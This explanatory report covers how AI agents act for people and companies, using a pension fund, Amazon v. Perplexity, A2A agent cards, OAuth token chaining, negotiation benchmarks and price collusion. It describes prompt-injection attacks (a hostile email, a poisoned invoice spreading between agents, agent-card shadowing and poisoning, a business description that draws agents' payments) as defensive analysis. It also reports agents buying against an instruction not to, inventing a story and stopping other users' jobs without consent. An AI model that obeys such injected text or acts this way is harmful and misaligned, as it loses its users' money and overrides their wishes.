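These limits should be no stricter for agents that declare themselves than for those that don't. If the fund makes declared agents wait two weeks and lets everyone else change their details at once, operators will learn not to declare their agents. The fund would do better to relax the limits when an agent brings good evidence. If Ruth used her fingerprint that morning to sign a permission that names the new account, the fund already has her confirmation and needn't ask again.

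### The receipt and the way to undo

*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes a shopper who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. When the shopper complains, the retailer's records show an order from the shopper's account, while the agent provider's records show an instruction not to buy. Both sets of records are accurate, but neither company has a full record of what happened.

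A receipt from the retailer wouldn't have prevented the purchase, but it would have let the shopper cancel before the shirt left the warehouse. A good receipt for Ruth would state what changed and when, which agent requested it (if the fund knows), what permission that agent showed, and how to reverse the change. The fund should keep a copy and send Ruth's somewhere the agent can't reach, because a hijacked agent can delete a receipt that goes only to an inbox it manages.

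The fund can easily undo the change if it keeps the old account details on file. Undoing it during the seven-day delay loses no money, because none has gone to the new account yet.

A UK firm would have a legal reason to take this seriously. The heads of four UK regulators wrote to ministers about personal AI agents on 16 November. They wrote that firms' obligations to customers continue when those customers act through an agent, according to KBY Technologies' *UK Regulators' Letter on Personal AI Agents*, which relies on two published summaries of the letter. A pension fund would therefore probably not be able to dismiss Ruth's missing $1,400 as a matter between her and her software.

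### One change of bank details, two agents

Here is how the fund would handle Ruth's request if her new account number ended in 4471:

| | Agent that declares itself | Agent in Ruth's browser |
|---|---|---|
| What the fund sees | A request with an operator's signature | Ruth's usual login |
| Who sent this? | The signature is valid and the fund accepts the operator | Someone who controls Ruth's account |
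| What did Ruth allow? | A change to the account ending in 4471, today only | Unknown |
| Do the fund's limits permit it? | Yes, after Ruth's confirmation and seven days | Yes, after Ruth's confirmation and seven days |
| What does the receipt record? | The operator, the permission and the confirmation | The login and the confirmation |
| How can Ruth undo it? | The fund restores the old account | The fund restores the old account |

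Now suppose the agent reads an email containing a prompt injection that gives the attacker's account number, ending in 9038. The agent treats the number as genuine and sends it to the fund.

If the agent has declared itself, its signature is still valid, so the request passes the first check. It fails the second because Ruth's permission covers only the account ending in 4471. The fund refuses the request and tells her why.

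If the agent is in Ruth's browser, the fund has no permission to compare with the request. It asks Ruth on her phone whether to pay her pension into the account ending in 9038. She will probably refuse if she reads the number. If she approves out of habit, she still has a week to notice the letter. The fund can also ask the new bank whether the account is in Ruth's name, which would probably expose the attacker before she had to do anything.

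The declared agent's request is therefore safer, because the fund can reject the wrong account without relying on Ruth's attention. But most of the protection comes from controls that apply in both cases, so the fund doesn't have to wait for agents to start signing their requests.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Some businesses prefer to block outside agents. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a web browser with an optional assistant that can shop for its user. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products weren't welcome in the store. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise the assistant and block it.

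Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and on a similar Californian law. It had a strong precedent in a 2016 ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western US, in a case between Facebook and a company called Power Ventures. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the court held that a platform can withdraw an outside company's access even if users have shared their logins with it.

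The district court agreed with Amazon on 9 March 2026 and ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon accounts. Judge Maxine Chesney found that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon" (Engadget, *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*).

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw out that order. Its reasoning depended on how Comet works, which *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes. Comet runs on the user's computer and requests pages from Amazon like any other browser. Its assistant takes screenshots of those pages and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions on where to go next. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The law punishes a person who accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges held that the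 assistant is a tool and the user is the person accessing Amazon. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make people criminals merely for using an AI browser.

Amazon asked the court to reconsider, but the court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The August ruling therefore stands, and the case continues in the district court.

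The ruling decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win under these two laws, on these facts. An agent that runs on its operator's servers and contacts Amazon from there might get a different result. The judges also wrote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, which could matter a great deal. Ropes & Gray point to hiQ Labs, which won an important CFAA ruling against LinkedIn over collecting public profiles. A court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban.

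Amazon has since turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. If Comet works differently from how the judges understood it, their reasoning may no longer apply. The day before the filing, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, with a message that unauthorised agents violate its conditions of use.

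### Must an agent identify itself, and may a site refuse it?

Amazon's best argument is that it has to deal with the consequences. If it can't tell which orders came from an agent, it can't warn the agent's users about a security flaw or investigate a sudden rise in mistaken purchases. Constantin reports that Amazon draws a comparison with food delivery apps, which order from restaurants on customers' behalf. Amazon says such services should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part. It also alleges that Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details, though Meta says Muse can't see passwords or payment methods. MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* (2026) reports that Amazon argued in its petition to the appeals court that the August ruling had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for agents that could be destructive.

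Perplexity's best argument is that customers are already allowed to shop at Amazon and can choose their own tools. The company compares its assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which fills in a customer's address and card details at checkout without asking the shop. Amazon replies that the assistant does much more than Safari, and that Perplexity itself has likened it to an efficient human shopper. The judges didn't settle which comparison was better. The digital rights group EFF, which supported Perplexity's position in court, also argues that users operate the tool.

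Perplexity also had an obvious reason not to identify the assistant, since Amazon had already said it would refuse it. When a site intends to refuse an agent, requiring the agent to identify itself in practice lets the site exclude it. Amazon also has commercial reasons to exclude agents. It complains that they bypass the personalised recommendations on its pages, but a customer comparing prices may want to bypass them.

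In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman comments on McCarthy (2026) and sees a difficult trade-off. Websites need to be able to shut out hostile traffic, but they will claim more control than they need. If each site can ban agents in its terms, ordinary people could break a contract by sending an agent to a site without reading its terms first. The ruling leaves them exposed to that risk because it treats the user as the one accessing the site.

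A rule could require agents to identify themselves before consequential actions, such as buying something or changing bank details, and also stop services from refusing them merely because they are agents. Services would get the evidence they need for the three checks, and operators would lose their best reason for hiding that they use agents. The rule would limit a business's freedom to choose how it sells. That is a serious objection for an ordinary shop, but a weaker one for a pension fund or a benefits office, because Ruth can't take her pension to a competitor that accepts agents.

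For now, businesses are deciding for themselves whether to admit outside agents. KBY Technologies cites a report in The Register that Walmart has invited outside agents through its own gateway, while United Airlines has banned transactions by unauthorised AI bots. A ban in the terms of service gives a business grounds to complain afterwards, but doesn't help the business recognise an agent in a customer's browser. Even a business that bans agents therefore needs to limit what a logged-in session can do.

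### What identification reveals about the user

Flanagan objects that identifying agents could expose the people who use them. Websites can already track visitors, but an agent's requests may also show what someone is trying to achieve and under what constraints. In Flanagan's example, a traveller needs a flight that suits a medical condition, fits a budget and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. An airline that sees the whole instruction learns far more than it would from a website visit. If several services can recognise the same agent, they can also combine what each knows.

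The first reply is that a service can verify authority without knowing whose authority it is. Flanagan also makes this point, and adds that a service may sometimes not need to identify the agent at all. An airline needs to know that the agent may buy this ticket and that someone will pay for it. It also needs the passenger's name to issue the ticket, but it doesn't need to know about the interview. A shop that answers a question about prices doesn't need to know anything about the customer.

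How much a signature reveals depends on whose key made it. If an operator signs for two million users with the same key, a service learns only that one of them is visiting. A mandate that contains the public key of Ruth's own agent reveals more, because every service that sees it can recognise her. The agent can avoid this by using a different key for each service. OpenID Connect similarly lets a login provider give each website a different identifier for the same person.

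The terms of a permission can also reveal information. If Tom's agent shows a supplier a mandate for up to $20,000, the supplier learns how much Tom is prepared to spend. AP2 partly avoids this by putting the budget in the payment mandate, which the merchant doesn't have to see.

The replies work less well when something goes wrong. If Ruth disputes a change to her bank details, the fund will want to know which agent made the request and on whose instructions, and an investigator may need to link records that the privacy measures kept apart. As a compromise, the operator could keep the link between the request and Ruth, and disclose it only when she asks or a court orders it.

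The operator still knows every service that Ruth's agent visits and what she wants from each one. She could avoid this by running an agent on her own computer. But if she signs its requests with a key published on her own website, every service that checks the signature will know it is her, because nobody else uses that key.

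## Connecting agents of organisations that have an agreement

Two companies that trade every week can agree in advance how their agents will deal with each other. This lets them prepare in more detail than Ruth's pension fund, which has to be ready for any agent that contacts it.

Suppose Tom's café chain buys its coffee from a roaster. Until now, someone at the café chain has emailed an order each week, and someone at the roaster has typed it into a computer. Both companies want their agents to do this instead.

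### What the two companies must settle

Reid and colleagues divide what the companies need into a contract and a shared technical layer. The contract binds the companies, while the technical layer carries and checks what their agents send. Most problems need something from both:

| What could go wrong | What the contract settles | What the technical layer does |
|---|---|---|
| An agent places an order that nobody authorised | Which orders bind the café chain | Checks the agent's identity and authority |
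| The agents understand a word differently | What "delivery" and "order" mean | Rejects messages with missing or badly formed fields |
| The companies disagree about a deal | Who decides, on what evidence, and how long either side has to cancel | Keeps records that both can check |
| An attacker takes over one of the agents | Who must tell whom, and how quickly | Monitors the traffic and can stop it |

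Reid and colleagues compare this to aviation. A flight from Sydney to Singapore involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, but it is routine because both countries follow a framework set by the International Civil Aviation Organization. Tom and the roaster can negotiate their own framework, but a seller on a large marketplace usually has to accept the operator's.

The companies should plan for incidents before they connect their agents. Suppose an attacker hides a prompt injection in an invoice that a coffee grower sends to the roaster. The roaster's agent follows the hidden instruction to copy the injected text into every message, so the text reaches the café chain with the next order confirmation. Lee and Tiwari, cited by Reid and colleagues, call this prompt infection. Each company might notice only one strange message and ignore it.

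The contract should therefore require both companies to report incidents and let either disconnect the agents at any hour without breaching it. Taint tracing can also help. Software labels each piece of text with its origin and keeps the label as the text moves between agents, so investigators could trace the strange message back to the invoice.

Organisations still have to settle all of this when their agents use the same protocol. *A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications* (King, Ramdhany and Liu, 2026) defines a "trust domain" by its shared rules and governance instead of by the protocol its agents use. Each domain has to decide which credentials it accepts, how it withdraws them and what records it needs. The paper also proposes that each company route its agents' messages through a gateway, a program that checks everything crossing the company's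 boundary. The gateway gives the café chain a single place to enforce its rules and cut the connection.

### What an agent card declares

The two agents would most likely communicate through A2A, the open standard that links WeChat to phone assistants. Google launched A2A in April 2025, and IBM merged a rival protocol into it that August. The first stable version, 1.0, came out in March 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation.

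The roaster starts by publishing an agent card, a file at a standard address on its website. An order then works like this:

1. The café chain's agent reads the card, which lists the roaster's agent's skills, its web address, the protocol versions it supports and, usually, how to log in.
2. The café chain's agent logs in and sends a message with the order.
3. The roaster's agent either answers immediately or opens a task with its own ID.
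4. If it opens a task, it reports progress, asks for anything it still needs and returns the result, such as an order confirmation.

Under the "opaque execution" principle in the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, agents can work together without seeing each other's plans, memory or tools. This protects the roaster's trade secrets, but it also means the café chain learns only what the roaster's agent reports.

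The café chain can verify some of what is on the card:

| What the card declares | What the café chain can verify | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The company that provides the agent | That the holder of a particular key signed the card | That the key belongs to the roaster, unless the roaster has confirmed this separately |
| Where to send orders | That nobody has changed the address since the roaster signed the card | That the roaster keeps the server secure |
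| How to log in | That the login works | That the roaster protects the credentials it receives |
| What the agent can do | Nothing from the card alone, though test orders help | That the agent does it reliably |

Signatures are optional, and so are the fields for the provider's name and the login methods, according to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*.

The roaster's software puts a card into a standard layout before signing it, because the same information in a different order would produce a different signature. The café chain's software puts the card into the same layout before checking the signature.

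*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide published by the Agentic AI Foundation, explains that the signature on a card shows whether anyone has altered the card. The café chain has to decide separately whether to trust the organisation behind the key, because an impostor could put the roaster's name on a card and sign it with their own key. The foundation therefore overstates what signed cards do when it says they provide "cryptographic identity verification".

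Companies with a contract can easily prevent this by exchanging public keys when they sign it. The café chain's agent should then reject cards signed with any other key.

Ghumare also describes two attacks that the security company Palo Alto Networks documented. In shadowing, the attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the web address, so orders go to the attacker. Checking the card against a known key stops this. In context poisoning, the attacker hides a prompt injection in the card's descriptions, which the other company's agent reads. A signature doesn't help if the attacker changed the description before the roaster signed it, so the café chain should treat even a signed card as untrusted text.

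The card describes only the roaster's agent. The roaster also needs to know who is ordering, but Schifter found at Eon that A2A doesn't carry the identity of the person behind a request.

### Exchanging a token between companies

When Maria's agent exchanged tokens, a single authorisation server held records of both Maria and the agent. The café chain and the roaster each have their own server, and the roaster's has no record of the café chain's logins.

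Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, describe how to connect the two. Their document is still an IETF draft. Applied to the coffee order, it works like this:

1. The café chain's agent finds the address of the roaster's authorisation server.
2. It sends the token it already has, which names Tom, to the café chain's own authorisation server and asks for a grant that the roaster's server will accept.
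3. The café chain's server checks the request and returns a signed grant. In the draft's example, the grant lasts 60 seconds.
4. The agent presents the grant to the roaster's server.
5. The roaster's server checks the signature with the café chain's public key. If it can identify Tom and the roaster's policy allows the request, it issues an access token.
6. The agent uses this token to place the order.

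The café chain vouches for Tom, but the roaster still decides what he can do in its systems.

The servers may have to translate the information in the token. The café chain might know Tom by his email address, while the roaster knows him by a customer number. The servers can also remove details that the other side doesn't need. In one of the draft's examples, a bank knows a customer's account type and transaction limit, but tells a payment company only the limit.

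Translation can also go wrong. Suppose a "buyer" at the café chain can spend up to $500, while a "buyer" in the roaster's system can order any amount on credit. If the servers copy the word unchanged, Tom's agent gains far more authority than he gave it, even though every signature is valid. The draft requires both sides to agree on what such terms mean, but leaves them to work out that agreement themselves.

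Anyone who copies a grant can use it, so Schwenkschuster and colleagues suggest making each grant short-lived and single-use, and having the roaster's server check which agent presents it. They also recommend that each grant name only one server. Otherwise, the roaster could present the café chain's grant to a third company and get access in Tom's name.

They also advise the roaster's server not to issue refresh tokens, which let software get new access tokens by itself. Tom's agent could use one to keep ordering coffee for months after he left the café chain. Without one, the agent has to go back to the café chain's server, which can refuse. His last access token would still work until it expired, unless the café chain could tell the roaster to cancel it sooner.

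A standard for such warnings, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile, already exists. *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (DeCock, 2026) reports that the standard leaves developers many choices, so the OpenID Foundation has prepared a stricter version to help different companies' systems work together. The foundation's members were due to vote on it by 10 October.

The IETF drafts are at very different stages:

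| Draft | What it would add | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and Authorization Chaining | The exchange described above | Approved by the IETF's steering group; waiting for final editing in August 2026 |
| Transaction Token Authorization Grant Profile | A way to remove details of a company's internal systems before a request leaves | Early proposal, revised twice in summer 2026 |
| Transaction Authorization Challenge | A way for the receiving service to demand a person's approval | Early proposal |
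| King and colleagues' framework | Requirements for gateways, credentials and records | Individual proposal from March 2026, due to expire on 16 September |

By late August, the draft by Schwenkschuster and colleagues was on course to become a Proposed Standard, the first formal level of internet standard. A company could reasonably build on it now, but writing the other three drafts into a long-term contract would be risky.

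The approval proposal deserves attention, though, because when an agent now asks its user to confirm something in a chat window, the service on the other side can't tell what the user agreed to, or whether the agent asked at all. Under the proposal, if the café chain's agent placed an unusually large order, the roaster's system could refuse it and return a signed description of what needs approval. The agent would have to pass this description on unchanged, and the token issued after approval would cover only that order.

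### What promises and reputation add

The token exchange works well when the roaster's server enforces limits on the roaster's own systems, but it's less useful when the roaster's agent acts for the café chain somewhere else.

Suppose the café chain lets the roaster's agent book couriers at the chain's expense, up to $500 in total. Several bookings could each fit within the limit but together exceed it, as with Tom's two espresso machines. Here, though, the chain doesn't control the software that should add them up.

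The two organisations can combine four mechanisms: policies, promises, credentials and reputation. Policies are the rules that the roaster's software enforces on its own agent. Before receiving any authority, the roaster's agent sends a signed promise based on those policies, for example that it will reject any booking that would take the total over the $500 limit. The café chain then issues a credential that states this limit and an expiry date. After the deliveries, the café chain compares the courier's receipts with the promise and records the result. This record is the roaster's reputation with the café chain, and it affects how much authority the chain grants next time.

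The promise makes the companies discuss the running total before any money is at stake, which a token exchange doesn't. But the café chain can't see whether the roaster's software enforces the promise, and finds out it was broken only after paying. Reputation also works slowly when companies deal only a few times a year. Their contract helps with both problems because it can require the roaster to repay anything over $500.

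A token exchange is probably enough for an order in the roaster's own system. If the roaster's agent will use the authority elsewhere, the café chain should also want the promise, and preferably a courier account with a hard limit of $500.

### Eighteen bags or eighteen crates

Even with every identity and permission in order, the agents can still misunderstand each other. Reid and colleagues give the example of a buyer's agent that sends a supplier's agent these three fields:

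```text
order_item = coffee
delivery_date = 03-07-2026
quantity = 18
```

The buyer's agent means 18 bags on 7 March. The supplier's agent reads 18 crates on 3 July.

Suppose the buyer is Tom's café chain, a bag costs $15 and a crate holds 12 bags. The café chain thinks it has ordered 18 bags of coffee, costing $270, for Saturday. The roaster has recorded an order for 216 bags, costing $3,240, which it will deliver 118 days later. A format check wouldn't catch either mistake, because the date is valid and 18 is a whole number.

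An agreed vocabulary would prevent two companies' agents from interpreting the same term differently. If the companies trade coffee, their contract could define "quantity" as the number of one-kilogram bags and require dates to start with the year. The technical layer could then reject 03-07-2026 and accept only 2026-03-07. But this works only for terms that somebody thought to define. The companies might define "bag" carefully and never notice that one of them uses "delivery date" for the day the coffee leaves the warehouse.

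Repeating the terms back can catch misunderstandings that nobody predicted. Reid and colleagues recommend that both agents send a structured statement of the terms before committing to a deal. The roaster's agent should state what the roaster's system is about to do: deliver 216 one-kilogram bags on 3 July 2026 for $3,240. Ordinary software at the café chain can compare that with the order the chain meant to place, and stop the deal if they differ. If the roaster's agent only copied the three fields, they would match even if the roaster's system had misinterpreted them.

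A clearance period gives people a last chance to intervene. If the agents agree the order on Monday 2 March and it becomes binding 24 hours later, someone at the café chain could notice that the usual $270 has become $3,240. This depends on someone checking the order, and the period can't be long if the coffee has to arrive on Saturday.

The contract also has to give the café chain the right to cancel. A2A has a command for cancelling a task, but its specification doesn't guarantee that cancelling will work, and the task may already be complete.

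If the order gets past all three controls, the companies need a clause in their agreement that sets which company's interpretation of the order applies. Otherwise, each can show that its agent followed instructions. The cafés will still have no coffee on 7 March, but the clause will determine who pays for the 216 bags.

Repeating the terms is the most worthwhile of the three, because it adds only one message per order and needs neither a complete dictionary nor an attentive employee. The companies should still agree a vocabulary, because an agent that stops every order to query the date isn't very useful.

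### Data that can't be recalled

The roaster can collect 18 unwanted crates, but it can't return information in the same way. Suppose the café chain also caters for events and asks the roaster to deliver coffee directly to a customer. The café chain's agent sends the customer's whole record, including her date of birth. If the café chain then deletes its own record, the roaster still has a copy, and the roaster's agent may already have passed it to a courier. The contract can require the roaster to delete its copy, but the café chain can't easily check that it has.

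It is much better to keep the data from leaving. Reid and colleagues recommend giving the agent placeholders instead of real values:

1. Separate software replaces the customer's details with labels such as `CUSTOMER_NAME`, `ADDRESS` and `DATE_OF_BIRTH`, and keeps the real values.
2. The agent writes "Deliver four bags to `CUSTOMER_NAME` at `ADDRESS`".
3. Before the message leaves, the software fills in the fields that the roaster is authorised to receive. It fills in the name and address, but would leave `DATE_OF_BIRTH` as a label.

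If a prompt injection makes the agent send all the data it has about the customer, the roaster still doesn't get her date of birth, because the agent never had it.

Placeholders can't protect information that the other company needs, such as the delivery address. They also work best for data in structured fields. A note that says "the bride's mother is diabetic, so bring sweetener" contains no name or number to replace, but it reveals someone's medical condition. A filter on outgoing messages may catch some of these notes but will miss others.

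Agents can also leak one supplier's information to another. If the café chain's agent negotiates with two roasters in the same session, it might mention the first one's price to the second. Reid and colleagues recommend keeping a separate working context for each counterparty.

Companies can sometimes work together without exchanging the data. In a 2025 trial organised by Swift, the international bank messaging network, 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer records.

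### Why neither company can test the whole system

The café chain and the roaster can each test their own agent thoroughly, but neither has the other's agent to test with. Each might run 500 practice orders without an error, and the first real order could still fail because the café chain's tests used one date format and counted in bags, while the roaster's used another and counted in crates.

A company can test its agent against a stand-in for the other side's agent. Reid and colleagues suggest using a second copy of the company's own agent, but note that this is less reliable than a joint test. It would not help with the coffee order, because both copies of the café chain's agent would read 03-07-2026 as 7 March. A better stand-in would use different units, formats and conventions, though the café chain would still have to guess which ones.

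In a joint test, the companies connect both agents in a sandbox, a copy of the system where orders have no real effect. They can place ambiguous orders, withdraw a permission halfway through, or compromise one agent to see whether the other passes on the attack. Testing each agent separately can't show how an attack spreads between them.

The contract should require these tests, and a new test after any major change, such as a switch to a different language model, which the other company wouldn't otherwise notice.

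Ghumare describes two tools from A2A's developers: the A2A Inspector, which shows the raw messages and checks them against the standard, and a testing kit that the project uses on its own software. These can show that both agents use A2A correctly. The messages about the 18 crates would still pass, because the standard doesn't define what "quantity" means.

Shared environments for testing agents' behaviour are still at an early stage. Reid and colleagues say several initiatives are developing environments where agents from different organisations can compete and cooperate, and cite Scaling Trust, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). A realistic environment would have to let organisations enter their own agents, run for long periods and share the results with all participants. The agents would also need different goals, since some failures appear only when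 the parties' interests conflict.

For now, two companies will usually have to build their own sandbox. This is manageable for a café chain and a roaster, but much harder for a marketplace whose members change every week.

### How much fragmented standards matter

Companies have largely avoided a contest between rival message standards. IBM's protocol became part of A2A, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google all support A2A in their cloud platforms. But two products that support A2A won't necessarily work together.

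One reason is that version 1.0 broke compatibility with software written for version 0.3. For example, the task status "working" became "TASK_STATE_WORKING", which an older program might not recognise. The official software kits can support both versions, but they aren't all released at the same time. Ghumare notes that the JavaScript kit for version 1.0 came out on 22 July, four months after the specification.

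Companies also implement different parts of the standard. Google Cloud's *AgentCard* describes a "trimmed" card with only five fields. The card has no fields for signatures or login methods, and it omits three fields that the full standard requires. The documentation for another Google Cloud product describes an older layout that includes signatures. A trimmed card may be adequate inside Google's own system, but a company that requires signed cards couldn't rely on it.

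Standards for agent identity are more fragmented than those for messaging. DeCock cites a count of more than 70 individual drafts proposed to the IETF's OAuth group alone. Reid and colleagues warn that companies could become dependent on one vendor's identity system, and that no institution is clearly responsible for making different vendors' systems work together. A2A also has no standard directory of agents and no shared definitions of their skills.

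How much this matters depends on the number of companies. Tom and the roaster can agree in their contract on the A2A version, the required card fields, the accepted keys and three months' notice of changes. Their developers might need a week or two to fix whatever still doesn't match.

If each of 40 companies made a separate arrangement with every other, they would need 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 arrangements. With a common framework, each company would connect once, making 40 connections. Large groups therefore have a strong reason to let a marketplace or industry body choose the standards, even though this gives it considerable power over them. A pair of companies has little reason to wait for the standards to settle if they can replace the identity system later without rewriting the rest.

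## What happens when agents bargain for parties with different interests

Suppose Tom would pay up to $20,000 for a set of espresso machines, and the supplier would accept as little as $15,000. Any price in between leaves both better off, but each wants as much of the $5,000 difference as possible. If their agents settle on $19,900, Tom pays $4,900 more than he needed to. The deal still passes every check described so far, because both identities are genuine, Tom's mandate covers the purchase, and the agents agree on what they are buying and selling.

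His spending limit would stop a $25,000 purchase, but it can't make his agent bargain well. A signature can't show whether the suppliers on his list were really competing.

### Whether a better model gets a better deal

The most realistic evidence comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a marketplace the company ran for 69 employees in December 2025. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. An agent with a $100 budget then traded on their behalf on Slack, without human approval of the deals. In the run whose results were honoured, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods in person.

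Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market at the same time. In two of the four, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The employees didn't know about this difference.

Opus agents got better terms than Haiku agents. For the same item, they charged $2.68 more as sellers and paid $2.45 less as buyers, in a market where the median price was $12. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

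The people with Haiku didn't seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of Haiku's deals 4.06 on average and Opus's 4.05, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 means fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance.

Anthropic doesn't report whether any agent exceeded its budget. The agents followed some odd instructions, including one to negotiate like a cowboy down on his luck. But one agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned, and another made up a story about moving into a new home.

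A better model doesn't always win the larger share of the gains. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 simulated negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each one, a buyer and a seller bargained over a quantity and a total payment, and the buyer knew more about demand. Stronger models created more total value, but how they divided it depended heavily on which company had made them. When models bargained with copies of themselves, the buyer got on average 70% of the gains with Alibaba's Qwen models, 50% with Google's Gemini models and 40% with OpenAI's models.

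Qwen's flagship is highly capable, but it kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to other companies' flagships. Among models from the same company, the more capable one did do better. Against the same GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9% of the gains and the weaker GPT-5-mini got 35.2%. Project Deal compared two models from one company, so its results may overstate how much capability matters.

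The gap in reliability was much larger. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and 0% for the flagship models. An agent that signs a loss-making contract has failed at its job even if it stays within its spending limit. Ordinary software can catch such contracts by calculating the profit before the agent signs. Liang and Xu deliberately left out such checks, so a company that uses these checks should do better.

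How a principal configures an agent also matters, but telling it to bargain aggressively may not help. In Project Deal, such instructions had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for sellers' higher asking prices. In Liang and Xu's simulations, the most important setting was how heavily the prompt penalised delay, which both agents knew. Delay penalties probably matter more because they change which offers are worth accepting, while aggressive instructions may change only the agent's tone.

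Other benchmarks suggest that agents lose by settling quickly. In one set of tests in *TERMS-Bench* (2026), Doubao 2.0 Pro closed deals in 2.14 rounds on average and scored 0.55 for the surplus it kept, while Claude Opus 4.6 took 4.39 rounds and scored at least 0.75. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) had 18 models buy from simulated suppliers. Accepting a supplier's first quote scored 0.50, and the models scored between 0.60 and 0.81. Scores varied four times as much between models as between types of supplier, so testing several models against the same simulated supplier can help a company choose one.

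### The first offer usually wins

Tom's agent might also choose badly among several suppliers. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, studied this in a simulated market that Microsoft built, with up to 100 customers' agents and 300 businesses' agents. The customers wanted a Mexican restaurant or a contractor that met all their requirements at the lowest price. The researchers scored each purchase as

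U = V × F − P,

where V is what a satisfactory order is worth to the customer, P is the price, and F is 1 if the business meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't. If a meal is worth $30 to a customer and costs $14, the customer gains $16 from the right restaurant and loses $14 at the wrong one.

When the software gave agents the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. But when the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

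One likely reason is that agents tended to take the first offer they received. They accepted it 60–100% of the time across the models and rarely chose the third. A restaurant would therefore gain more from replying quickly than from cutting its prices.

Some agents were also easy to manipulate. When a business put a prompt injection in its description, GPT-4o and two small open models often sent it all their payments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected.

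Bansal and colleagues didn't test strong models against weak ones. Their customers were simulated, so no real person could notice a bad deal. They don't report any agents going over budget, but an agent that takes the first offer hasn't followed an instruction to find the lowest price. The weakest model, Qwen3-14B, sometimes bought far too much for no clear reason. Newer models may compare offers better. Tom can check his own agent by sending it a reasonable test offer, then a better one a minute later.

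### When every user has their own agent

Agents can also do badly when a reasonable compromise is available. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested five models in 77 scenarios where several people had to share something. Researchers shared a computing budget, developers shared a queue for merging code, patients competed for appointments at a full clinic, and groups placed a joint order or booking. In each setting, groups did worse when each person had their own agent than when one agent served everyone, even if the separate agents could message each other.

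With Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64% of the best possible result for the computing budget, while separate agents achieved 30%. For the code queue, the single agent achieved 92% and separate agents 81%. In the joint orders and bookings, the single agent honoured one user's special request about twice as often, on average across the scenarios, as the separate agents.

Larger groups often stalled. When the number of agents sharing the computing budget rose from four to sixteen, the share of GPT-5.6-sol agents that did anything fell from 82% to 25%. GPT and Qwen agents also stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did.

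The joint orders went wrong in a different way. If one person asked for only a side dish, for example, the agent placing the order had almost always been sent that request, but it had the message in view in only 47–67% of cases when it ordered. In at least 65% of runs with each model, an agent also made a change that went against the request, such as removing an item the person wanted.

Paliskara and colleagues reran failed attempts with software that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 then honoured the request in 73.1% of the reruns, compared with 45.5% without the block. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the success rate of separate Opus 5 agents from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%.

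These results don't mean that Tom and his supplier should share an agent. A shared agent would know that Tom would pay $20,000 and that the supplier would accept $15,000, and somebody would have to tell it how to divide the $5,000 between them. A single agent suits colleagues who share a budget much better than it suits a buyer and a seller who disagree about the price.

### How pricing agents keep prices high without communicating

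Tom could have an excellent agent and still overpay if every supplier's agent charges a high price. Suppose two roasters sell the same coffee, which costs them $10 a bag, and customers buy 100 bags a week. If both charge $15, each sells 50 bags and makes a profit of $250 a week.

If one roaster cuts its price to $14, it might sell 80 bags and make $320. Its rival then matches the cut, and both make $200 a week from then on. The cut gains the first roaster $70 once and costs it $50 every week afterwards, so by the third week it has lost money. If a dollar next week is worth δ dollars to the roaster today, it does better to keep the price at $15 when

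50 × δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 70,

or when δ is at least about 0.58. Neither roaster has to send the other a message. Each only has to see the other's price and expect a cut to start a price war. Competition law generally prohibits agreements to fix prices, but a seller that merely watches a rival and responds usually breaks no law.

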